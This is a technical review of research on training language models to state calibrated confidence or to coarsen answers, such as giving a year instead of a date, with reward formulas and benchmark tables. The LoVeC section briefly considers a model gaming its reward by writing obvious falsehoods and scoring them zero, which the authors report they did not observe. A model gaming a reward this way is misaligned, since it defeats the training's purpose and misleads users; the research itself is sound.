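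The researchers tested whether the doubts were justified by turning each one into a short question and asking the model. For Mistral's biographies, 81% of the doubts named a specific detail that the model then got wrong. The figure was 55% on LongFact, a set of questions about general topics where the model made few errors to begin with. The other doubts were vague or concerned facts the model could state correctly.

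Training on another model's errors worked less well. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on data built from Mistral's answers rather than its own, its accuracy on biographies was 69.2% instead of 71.4%, and fewer of its expressions of uncertainty were justified. The difference is small, but it fits the objection by Yona and colleagues that a fixed set of examples can't suit models with different knowledge.

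### A test with a fixed list of details

A model in the LoGU experiments could choose which details to include, so it could raise its accuracy by avoiding difficult ones. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by many of the same researchers, prevents this by naming the details that each answer must cover. For example, one request asks for a paragraph about the actor Ben Whishaw with his date and place of birth, university, spouse, occupation and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests, covering people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each detail also has a short question with a known answer.

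The researchers first ask the model each short question five times. If it never answers correctly, they count the detail as unknown to the model. They then check whether the long answer states the known details correctly and expresses doubt about the unknown ones.

Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were told to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, none did so for more than 6% of the details they didn't know. These models are now old, but the benchmark also tested LoGU-style training. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

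| | Unknown details marked as doubtful | Known details stated correctly | All details handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Trained on long answers | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 |
| Trained on long and short answers | 34.2 | 65.7 | 53.6 |

Training made the model express doubt far more often but brought almost no overall improvement, because the model stopped stating many details it could get right. This loss is probably somewhat overstated, since a detail counts as known even if only one of the five short answers was correct, and expressing doubt is reasonable when a model gets a date right one time in five. Still, the result is much less encouraging than LoGU's accuracy figures, which do not count the correct claims a model leaves out.

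Skills learned on long answers carried over to short questions better than the reverse. After training only on short questions, Llama 3 marked just 13.4% of the unknown details in its long answers.

### Giving each sentence a score

An admission such as "I am not sure when she was born" gives the reader no date at all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, instead let the model state the date and follow the sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with Wikipedia or search results and gives it a truth score on the same scale. With both scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

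*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*),

where *f* is the truth score and *c* the model's confidence. The published code rescales this, stretches the differences and adds a small bonus for truth. The table shows what a sentence then earns.

| Confidence given | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.1 | −31.6 |
| 9 | 32.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| 0 | −30.1 | 31.6 |

A false sentence with a score of 0 gets almost as many points as a true sentence with a score of 10, so the training penalises the mismatch between truth and confidence and hardly penalises the error itself. Raising the score from 9 to 10 gains 0.7 points if the sentence is true and loses 49 if it is false, so a 10 is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below about 1.5%.

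In principle, a model could exploit this reward by writing obvious falsehoods and scoring them 0. The bonus for truth and separate rewards for informative, correctly formatted answers discourage this. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with ordinary ones and found similar length, accuracy and variety of wording. They also read 100 answers from each version and found no sign of the model exploiting the reward.

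They trained one version with GRPO and another with DPO. Each DPO pair contains the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's scores and once with random wrong scores. The table compares both versions with LUQ, an earlier method that estimates confidence by sampling several answers and measuring how much they agree. All the results are for biographies by Llama 3 8B. The three trained versions scored a fixed text, so they could not improve their results by writing different claims.

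| | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |
| GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |

The confidence scores became far more accurate, but their ranking of the sentences barely improved. Much of the gain therefore came from learning what the scores should mean, and less from telling true sentences from false ones. LUQ's estimate and the trained model's score seem to contain different information, since averaging them raised the rank correlation by about five points. LoVeC on its own is faster because it writes its scores along with the answer, which took about a twentieth of the time LUQ needed.

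Reinforcement learning also taught the model to treat the scores as a scale. For a false sentence about a piece of software, the GRPO version's most likely score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. For the version trained only with fine-tuning, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10.

A score for a whole sentence can still hide where the doubt lies, just as "probably" can in front of a full date.

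### Training accuracy and calibration separately

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a method that gives a confidence to each atomic claim. The model first reasons about what it could write and how sure it is of each point. It then lists the claims with confidences between 0 and 1, and the final answer uses only claims from this list.

Unlike LoVeC, CURE aims to make the claims more accurate as well as to improve the scores. The obvious way to do both is to add the two goals together. Liu and Wang tried this with the reward

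sum over all claims of *z* + (1 − (*z* − *p*)²) − 0.6,

where *z* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *p* is the model's confidence. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards a good Brier score. The 0.6 is a charge for each claim, which stops the model from listing as many as it can.

For any single claim, this reward is highest on average when the confidence is honest. Yet after training with it, about 95% of the model's confidence scores were above 0.9. Two things seem to have caused this. As training made the claims more accurate, high confidence was right most of the time, so the model lost little by using it everywhere. The other cause is that GRPO compares whole answers. Suppose the model writes two lists of ten claims:

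- The first has nine true claims and one false one, all with a confidence of 0.95. It earns 12.1.
- The second has seven true claims at 0.9 and three false ones at 0.3. It earns 10.7.

The second list's confidence scores are much more useful, but the first list gets a higher reward because more of its claims are true. GRPO then makes everything in the first list more likely, including the 0.95 on the false claim. The quality of the confidence scores does affect the reward, but differences in accuracy affect it more.

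CURE avoids this by training in three stages:

1. Fine-tuning teaches the format, using lists in which another model has corrected the confidences after a fact check. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. DPO trains calibration. For each question, the researchers take the worst-calibrated of four answers and have another model correct its confidences and the reasoning behind them. The claims stay the same, so the model can learn only about confidence from the pair.
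3. GRPO trains accuracy. Each true claim earns 0.4 and each false one loses 0.6. The program applies this reward only to the words of the claims and masks the confidence scores and the reasoning about them, so that this stage does not train them directly.

The reward in the third stage matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

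The next table compares the joint reward with separate training for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false claims. The joint version shown is the best of several and gives extra weight to whichever kind of claim was rarer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration or accuracy training | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
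| Separate stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Separate training was clearly better at telling true claims from false ones, as measured by AUROC. The two methods are close on the other measures, and the joint reward has the better Brier score. Liu and Wang's case against joint training therefore depends mostly on AUROC. They have a reason to prefer it, since a model can get a good ECE without telling true claims from false ones. But an AUROC of 0.667 is modest, below the usual range of the methods that Yona and colleagues reviewed.

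### Why better accuracy came with worse calibration

The results for biographies are more mixed. The table shows them after each stage.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After fine-tuning | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| After training for relevant, checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After calibration training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
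| After accuracy training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, while another group's model, trained for factual accuracy alone, reached only 47.1%. But calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly. Liu and Wang explain that the original model gave nearly all its claims low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. This could explain its lower calibration error but not its higher AUROC, which does not depend on the overall level of confidence.

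The comparison is also uneven because CURE's model writes its confidence as a number, while the researchers calculated the original model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in each claim. Learning to write numbers made calibration much worse at first, and the second stage reversed most of that decline. The pairs in that stage do not correct any claims, so the rise in accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7% is surprising. Part of the rise may come from CURE dropping low-confidence claims from its answers, since better confidence scores would let it drop more of the false ones.

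### One biography and four thresholds

Suppose a model trained in this way lists seven claims about Valdorf, and a fact-checker later finds that four of them are true.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Valdorf was a botanist. | 0.98 | Yes |
| She died in 1871. | 0.93 | Yes |
| She studied in Uppsala. | 0.85 | Yes |
| Her herbarium went to Berlin. | 0.82 | No |
| She outlived her teacher. | 0.60 | Yes |
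| She described forty mosses. | 0.55 | No |
| She died on 14 March. | 0.40 | No |

A program can now keep only the claims at or above a chosen threshold.

| Threshold | Claims kept | Accuracy | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 57% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 100% | 2 |

CURE's standard threshold is 0.8, and it prints the confidence after each claim it keeps. The biography would read: "Valdorf was a botanist (0.98) who studied in Uppsala (0.85). She died in 1871 (0.93), and her herbarium went to Berlin (0.82)." This omits the true claim about her teacher but keeps the false one about the herbarium. Discrimination matters so much for filtering because no threshold can remove a false claim and keep a true one if, as here, the model gave the false claim higher confidence.

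The answer can keep the year of death and drop the day only because the model listed them as separate claims. One of Liu and Wang's examples for teaching the format also separates a specific claim from a vaguer one, this time about the Haymarket riot of 1886 in Chicago. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two strikers the day before the riot, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The final answer uses the vaguer claim, which is a simple case of coarsening.

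A developer can change the confidence threshold without retraining the model, so a medical service might choose 0.95 and a brainstorming tool 0.5. The penalty for each claim during training has a more lasting effect. When Liu and Wang raised it from 0.6 to 1.0, so that even a true claim received no net reward, the model became cautious and left out more correct information.

### A joint reward that worked, and marks during reasoning

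The joint reward does not always fail. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to answer factual questions and then state a single confidence in each answer. A correct answer with confidence *p* earned 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one lost *p*². With *z* as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this reward equals *z* − (*z* − *p*)², which is, apart from a constant, the reward that made Liu and Wang's model overconfident.

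Here, training reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and slightly raised its accuracy, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model gave a confidence above 0.7 to 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and to 3.9% afterwards. It did more than lower its confidence on every answer, because its Brier score was 0.166 (lower is better), and it would have scored 0.23 if it had always stated its average accuracy.

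The task probably explains the difference. Each answer had one confidence and was either right or wrong, so the reward for confidence was not diluted across dozens of claims. The model was also wrong about two thirds of the time, so giving high confidence everywhere would have greatly reduced its reward. Long answers from a fairly accurate model have neither advantage.

A score at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a version that writes a special marker in its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. The reward depends on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared:

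| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the expected reward is 3.5*p* with the marker and 7*p* − 2 without it, so using the marker is better when *p* is below about 57%. An extra penalty discourages the model from writing the marker more than twice.

Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from the model finishing its answers properly, since it gave a final answer in the required form 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards.

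The marker is most useful as a signal to search. In one test, a small classifier used the model's internal activity around the first marker to decide whether to fetch documents. It triggered searches for 88.2% of the questions the model would have got wrong, compared with 15.1% before training. About 83% of the searches were for such questions. The marker shows roughly where the reasoning became doubtful, but it does not give the reader a confidence level for each claim in the final text.

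### Training on the model's own consistency

Eikema and colleagues aimed for faithful uncertainty, so they could use the model's own repeated answers as the target instead of the fact-checker or answer key that all the methods described so far need. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many obscure subjects. For each answer, they measured how many of the other nine did not contradict it, and chose a matching phrase. An answer compatible with about half of the others got "possible", and one compatible with more than 90% got "certain". Another model rewrote the answer to include the phrase. Fine-tuning the original model on the results took about two and a half hours on one processor.

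Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, where a model that states everything plainly scores 0.5. Instructing the model to express uncertainty had produced a score of only 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions and lost up to about three percentage points of accuracy. Its mix of answers hardly changed, so the training altered how it worded its answers rather than which answers it tended to give.

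However, a faithful answer can be odd to read. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." More than half of its answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". The model often gave a different name each time it was asked, so its confidence in each name was low, but a reader gains little from being given a name and told it must be wrong. "I don't know" would be shorter and clearer. "Impossible" is also too strong, since it covers answers that the model gives up to one time in ten.

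In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal with reinforcement learning and extend it to longer answers. Their method, RLMF, has the model state its confidence after each sentence. RLMF estimates the model's internal confidence in that sentence from other sampled answers. The reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, calibration and correct format.

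The new part is a test of self-judgement. After the model has written an answer, the program asks it what share of its confidence scores were faithful, and compares this prediction with the measured share:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − measured share)².

If an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that three of an answer's four scores are faithful. The multiplier is almost 2 if the model predicts 70%, but 1.58 if it predicts 10%. Less faithful answers get no boost, so a model cannot gain by writing bad answers and judging them accurately. The method trains the prediction only indirectly, by reinforcing faithful answers that the model also judges well. Liu and colleagues report that the predictions improved during training.

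The table shows average results over ten sets of questions after training on 2,000 PopQA questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, Brier score | Qwen3 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3 8B, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgement | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
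| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning worked for Qwen3 on PopQA but failed elsewhere, and its faithfulness was as low as 0.20 on one set. RLMF scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets, including mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, averaged 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3. Liu and colleagues use another model to turn the confidence numbers into phrases that suit the text. This avoids the repetitive wording of Eikema and colleagues' model and keeps nearly all the faithfulness.

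The reason self-judgement helps so much is less clear, since it only adjusts the size of a reward the model already receives. The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers picked those on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they used random questions instead, Qwen3's faithfulness was 0.76 and its accuracy only 23%.

Using consistency as the target may make a model's confidence less accurate. Adding self-judgement made Llama's confidence scores more faithful but raised its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26, so its internal confidence matched the truth less well. A model can become more faithful by changing its scores to fit its answers, or by repeating its answers more consistently, including the wrong ones. Eikema and colleagues guarded against the second by leaving the mix of answers almost unchanged. RLMF rewards accuracy and calibration to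 keep the model's confidence in line with the truth, but Llama's results suggest that these rewards do not fully prevent a mismatch.

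## Answering a question less precisely when unsure

A model that is unsure of a claim can coarsen it instead of leaving it unchanged and marking how far to trust it. Coarsening reduces the claim's granularity, or level of detail, for example by giving a year instead of a day or a country instead of a city. If Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, then he was also born in March 1879, in 1879, in the 1870s and in the nineteenth century. A model that is unsure of the day can give the most precise of these dates that it has good grounds for.

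The answer "1879" shows which part of the date the model is confident about, unlike "probably 10 March 1879", and it is true without a qualifier. However, giving only the year omits the day even when the model had it right.

### How people choose a level of detail

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes people's choice of how precisely to answer as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a wide estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information. In one study, people who knew that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 compared two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the correct number.

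Yaniv and Foster explained such preferences by measuring an error against the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = (true value − middle of the range) / width of the range.

The middle of the range "120–140" is about 1.5 times the range's width from the correct answer, 159, while the middle of "130–132" is 14 times that range's width away. By this measure the narrower range is much worse, even though its middle is slightly closer to 159.

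*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) studied how people choose how precisely to answer. In it, 44 students answered 42 questions, choosing for each from several scales that ran from the full range of possibilities down to an exact value such as a year. Answers on the finest scale were right 56% of the time. If the students had used that scale for every question, only 5% would have been right, so they evidently kept it for things they knew well. People did much worse when they had to reach a set level of certainty. Another 43 people gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, and only 43% of these contained the answer.

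*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) proposed a simple rule for choosing how precisely to answer from memory. For example, a witness asked when an accident happened considers an answer to the nearest minute, then the nearest five minutes, then the nearest quarter of an hour, and gives the first one that meets a set level of confidence, such as 90%. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which people recalled a filmed robbery. About 90% of their statements were correct both soon after the film and 40 days later, but the later statements were less precise.

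Under this rule, someone who knows almost nothing can still pass the threshold with a useless answer, such as "between noon and midnight". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) therefore added a second condition, a minimum level of informativeness. People who know little often cannot meet both conditions. When participants could not, they frequently gave an answer they were not sure enough of rather than one that was too vague. Where the experiment allowed it, they could answer "don't know" instead.

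### Giving credit for a coarser answer

Early language models had no strong preference for detail. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Can Language Models Be Specific?* that "He is a person" is correct but meaningless. When they gave models such as BERT and GPT-2 two correct answers, the models chose the more specific one only about 60% of the time.

Chat models tend to answer more precisely than their knowledge supports. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born, and it gave three different dates, all wrong except for the year, 1958. An ordinary test would give no credit for the correct year.

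GRANOLA-EQ is a test that accepts answers at several levels of precision. It has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 correct answers each, ordered from most to least precise. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A language model wrote the less precise answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a hand check of 124 questions, all of these answers were correct, though a few were trivial or in the wrong order.

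An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ × (*i* − 1)),

where *i* is the level it matches, with 1 as the finest, and λ sets how quickly the value falls. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so this measure shares the weakness that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests, and a model loses nothing by guessing.

Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), a method that needs no training. The model answers the same question several times. A language model then combines the answers into the most specific statement consistent with all of them, or returns "IDK" if they have nothing useful in common. If the answers are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, DRAG returns Germany, whereas a majority vote would return Hamburg.

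With ordinary decoding, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50% of the questions wrong. DRAG reduced this to a little over a third. Telling the model to say "IDK" when unsure removed about as many errors, but the model then declined to answer 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. DRAG gave correct but coarse answers to about 20% of the questions, while the IDK instruction did so for about 5%.

Accuracy under DRAG also stayed high for obscure subjects when coarser answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some information about rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that some of the correct answers may be guesses, since a model can answer "Russia" based on a Russian-sounding name without any information about the person.

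### Scoring a date by how much it narrows things down

The GRANOLA measure reduces the score by the same factor at every step, whether the step discards a little information or a lot. In November 2026 Ellinger and Groh proposed a score that depends on how many possibilities an answer rules out. For a correct answer at level ℓ it is

*G*(ℓ) = log(Ω_prior / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω_prior / Ω*).

Here Ω_prior is the uncertainty before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the uncertainty that remains after it, and Ω* is what remains after the finest possible answer. For dates, Ω_prior is a span of 1,000 years. An answer that gives the correct day leaves 1/365 of a year and scores 1, while one that gives only the correct year leaves one year and scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), about 0.54. For places, uncertainty is the number of cities that remain possible out of the 1,092 in the data, so a correct country scores 0.51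 and a correct continent 0.18.

Any wrong answer scores −1, and giving no answer scores 0. Suppose a model is 50% sure of the day someone was born and 95% sure of the year. The table adds plausible values for the other levels of precision.

| Answer | Score if correct | Model's confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Month | 0.73 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Year | 0.54 | 95% | 0.46 |
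| Decade | 0.36 | 98% | 0.33 |
| Century | 0.18 | 99% | 0.17 |
| No answer | 0 | – | 0 |

The year scores 0.46, while the day and silence both score 0. The day would score higher than the year if the model were more than 73% sure of the day. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a different rule, under which a witness with a 90% threshold who was 80% sure of the day would give only the year. With the score used here, the day would be the better answer, by 0.60 to 0.46.

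The result depends heavily on the penalty for errors. Without a penalty, the expected scores would be 0.50 for the day and 0.51 for the year, and a model would have almost no reason to prefer the year. Because every error carries the same penalty, a less precise answer also needs more confidence to be worth giving. Giving the day scores better than not answering if the model is more than 50% confident, but the threshold is 65% for the year and 85% for the century.

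The score makes no allowance for near misses, so answering 15 March instead of 14 March loses as much as naming the wrong century. The people in Yaniv and Foster's study, by contrast, readily forgave a range that just missed. The score is also calculated as if the person asking knew nothing beyond the 1,000-year span. Most people who ask about Einstein's birthday already know that he was born in the nineteenth century, so that answer tells them nothing new, but it still scores 0.18.

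### An answer as a set of possibilities

Most answers, unlike dates and places, have no ready-made levels of precision. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats every answer as a set of possibilities. "Los Angeles" is a set with one member, "a coastal city" is a much larger set, and "I don't know" amounts to the set of all possible answers, which makes abstaining the extreme case of being vague.

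Their method builds these sets from the model's own answers:

1. The model, Llama 3 8B, answers a question 100 times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing.
2. The most common answer forms the first set. A language model then adds other answers in order of similarity, so that the set covers 20 of the 100 replies, then 30, and so on. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
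3. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that should be true of the answers inside it and false of those outside.
4. On questions with known answers, a statistical test finds how many replies a set must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

The final step's guarantee on errors holds only on average and for questions similar to those in the test, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

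When the model was asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, its most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. A larger set of answers produced "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. A still larger set produced an answer that left out the region and was correct. This last answer is safer than the first, but it tells a reader who wanted a city little more than the country.

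Giving less precise answers worked much better than declining to answer on SimpleQA, where the model was rarely sure enough to give a precise answer. When its answers were vague enough, Llama also made fewer errors than GPT-4o. This comparison favours Llama, because the grader gave vague answers full credit, GPT-4o did not make its own answers less precise, and GPT-4o wrote the vague claims for Llama. Jiang and colleagues separately measured how informative the answers were and found that informativeness fell steadily as accuracy rose.

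Asking for 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting directly, using 3,770 examples from the full procedure. Given a claim and a required level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain", the trained model makes the claim vague enough to suit that level. On individual claims from biographies, it followed the requested level better than a model given a similar instruction without this training. Rewriting a whole biography raises further problems because each claim may need a different level of detail.

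### Training towards more detail

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) address answers that are less precise than they need to be. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may say "the United States" even though it could name Honolulu, or even the hospital. The researchers train the model in two stages, using 3,000 questions with answers at several levels of precision.

In the first stage, the model answers each question. If the answer is correct but coarse, the model learns to give one from the next finer level. If it is already at the finest level, the program skips the question. If it is wrong, the model learns to say "I don't know". The second stage rewards each answer according to its level *j*, with 1 as the finest:

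- 1/√*j* for a correct answer
- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness on GRANOLA questions from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. On general knowledge questions like those in TriviaQA, the training mainly taught the model when not to answer. It declined about a third of the TriviaQA questions after training. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but its correct answers fell from 53.5% to 47.2% of all questions.

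The first stage treats partly correct answers as wrong. If the botanist Henrike Valdorf died on 2 June 1871 and the model answers "14 March 1871", its answer matches none of the accepted ones. The model then learns to say "I don't know" even though it had the year right, a problem Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the second stage, "1871" receives a reward of about 0.71 if the year is the second level, but this could correct the problem only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

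The first stage can also teach the model details it did not know, because the more precise answers come from the dataset. Ellinger and Groh cite evidence that training on new facts may increase hallucination. Answers can also become longer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' errors and found that in 13% of them the answer was much longer than before. They suspect the models had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

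### Training on what the model already repeats

Ellinger and Groh base the level of detail on how consistently the model answers. They asked each model for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, 20 times per question. The training answer is the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 replies support. If the replies give different days but 18 of them put the date in 1879, the model learns to answer "1879". If no value has that much support, it learns to say "I don't know". The researchers rewrote the model's own replies to give this answer, keeping most of the original wording.

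This method needs a fixed list of levels. For other kinds of question, such as who founded a company or where someone studied, they used a recognition test instead. For example, GRANOLA-EQ gives three answers for where Toby Shapshak studied: Rhodes University, the town of Makhanda, and South Africa. At each level, the program checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to 20 wrong ones of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. It starts at the coarsest level and keeps the last level the model passes before its first failure. A model that passes for the town but not the university would learn to answer with the town.

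The recognition test produced only 69 to 85 training answers per model, most of them at the coarsest level, compared with 3,000 to 4,300 from repeated replies. Passing the test also does not prove that the model could have produced the answer unaided.

The researchers trained four open models this way, LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The table shows the average score, multiplied by 100, on people the models had not seen in training. A model that never answered would score 0. "Best fixed level" means cutting every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year, and choosing the level that scored highest on the test itself.

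| Model and questions | Before training | After training | Best fixed level | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −32.6 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 20.0 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 | 18.0 |
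| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 19.7 |

The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question and beat the best fixed level, so they didn't just learn to make every answer equally vague. Some of these margins are small enough to be due to chance, and LFM's 3.5 on dates is barely better than refusing every question. On questions about places, DRAG did better than training for both Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 answers and a further step for every question, while a trained model answers once.

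A control experiment with LFM supports the idea that agreement among replies caused the improvement. When the researchers trained LFM on single replies at their original level of detail, its accuracy on dates stayed at about 13%. Training it on the shared values for the same questions raised its accuracy to 58%.

The gains on places come entirely from fewer wrong answers. Ministral's score on places rose even though its share of correct answers fell from 44% to 32%. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered the score on places for all four models, so training is worthwhile for places only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

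The method also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but before training, Gemma gave his birth date as 29 January 1898. All 20 of its replies gave the year as 1898, so the trained model shortened the date to "1898".

### Vaguer when less sure

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on new kinds of question. They measured each original model's confidence in its answers by the probabilities of the words, and compared the answers with the highest and lowest confidence. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, the trained model was more likely to give a less precise answer when the original model's confidence was low. The odds of a less precise answer were 11 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence for Qwen on GRANOLA questions, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA. The pattern mostly held after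 they accounted for the length and detail of the original answers, though it was weak on TruthfulQA.

The models therefore learned a behavior that carries over to questions without a fixed list of levels. To judge whether the new answers were also better, the researchers used four kinds of GRANOLA question that were not in the training: who wrote something, who owns it, whom a person married, and which record label represents a musician. Under their rule, a correct answer ranks above an abstention, which ranks above a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more precise one ranks higher.

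By this rule, the three smaller models improved. Qwen's trained version won 39% of comparisons with the original and lost 12%. In the rest, the two versions tied or were both wrong. Gemma's trained version won 14% and lost 47%. The next table shows how Gemma's answers changed.

| Gemma | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 23.7% | 50.9% |
| After training | 36.2% | 61.0% | 2.8% |

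Gemma declined half the questions before training and almost none afterwards. The share it answered correctly rose by 11 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly rose by 37. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won, it had abstained and the trained version had answered wrongly.

The training data probably contributed to this. Gemma's replies about famous people usually agreed with each other, so only 105 of its 4,339 training answers from repeated replies were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. With so few examples of declining, Gemma may have learned to always answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that their threshold of 16 replies out of 20 encouraged models to answer too often, but they did not retrain with a stricter one.

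When simply told to give a broader answer if unsure of details, and to decline if even that was doubtful, Gemma scored 33.0 on places, twice its score after training. On dates, it scored only 7.4 with this instruction, compared with 15.5 after training. Gemma was the largest model in the study but is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether those would benefit from this kind of training.

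### Why "an author" wins

Ellinger and Groh also compared each model with a program that always gives the same generic answer to a given type of question, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book or "someone" when asked whom a person married. The researchers counted these answers as correct because they are always true. The table shows how the models compared with the program, as a percentage of questions.

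| | Model wins, before training | Model wins, after training | Tie, after training | Generic answer wins, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 5.1 | 61.9 |
| Ministral | 11.5 | 34.4 | 1.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen | 20.3 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Gemma | 25.2 | 31.8 | 4.1 | 63.9 |

Training led all four models to give more answers that were both correct and more specific than the generic ones. But the generic answer won more often than it lost against each model, both before and after training.

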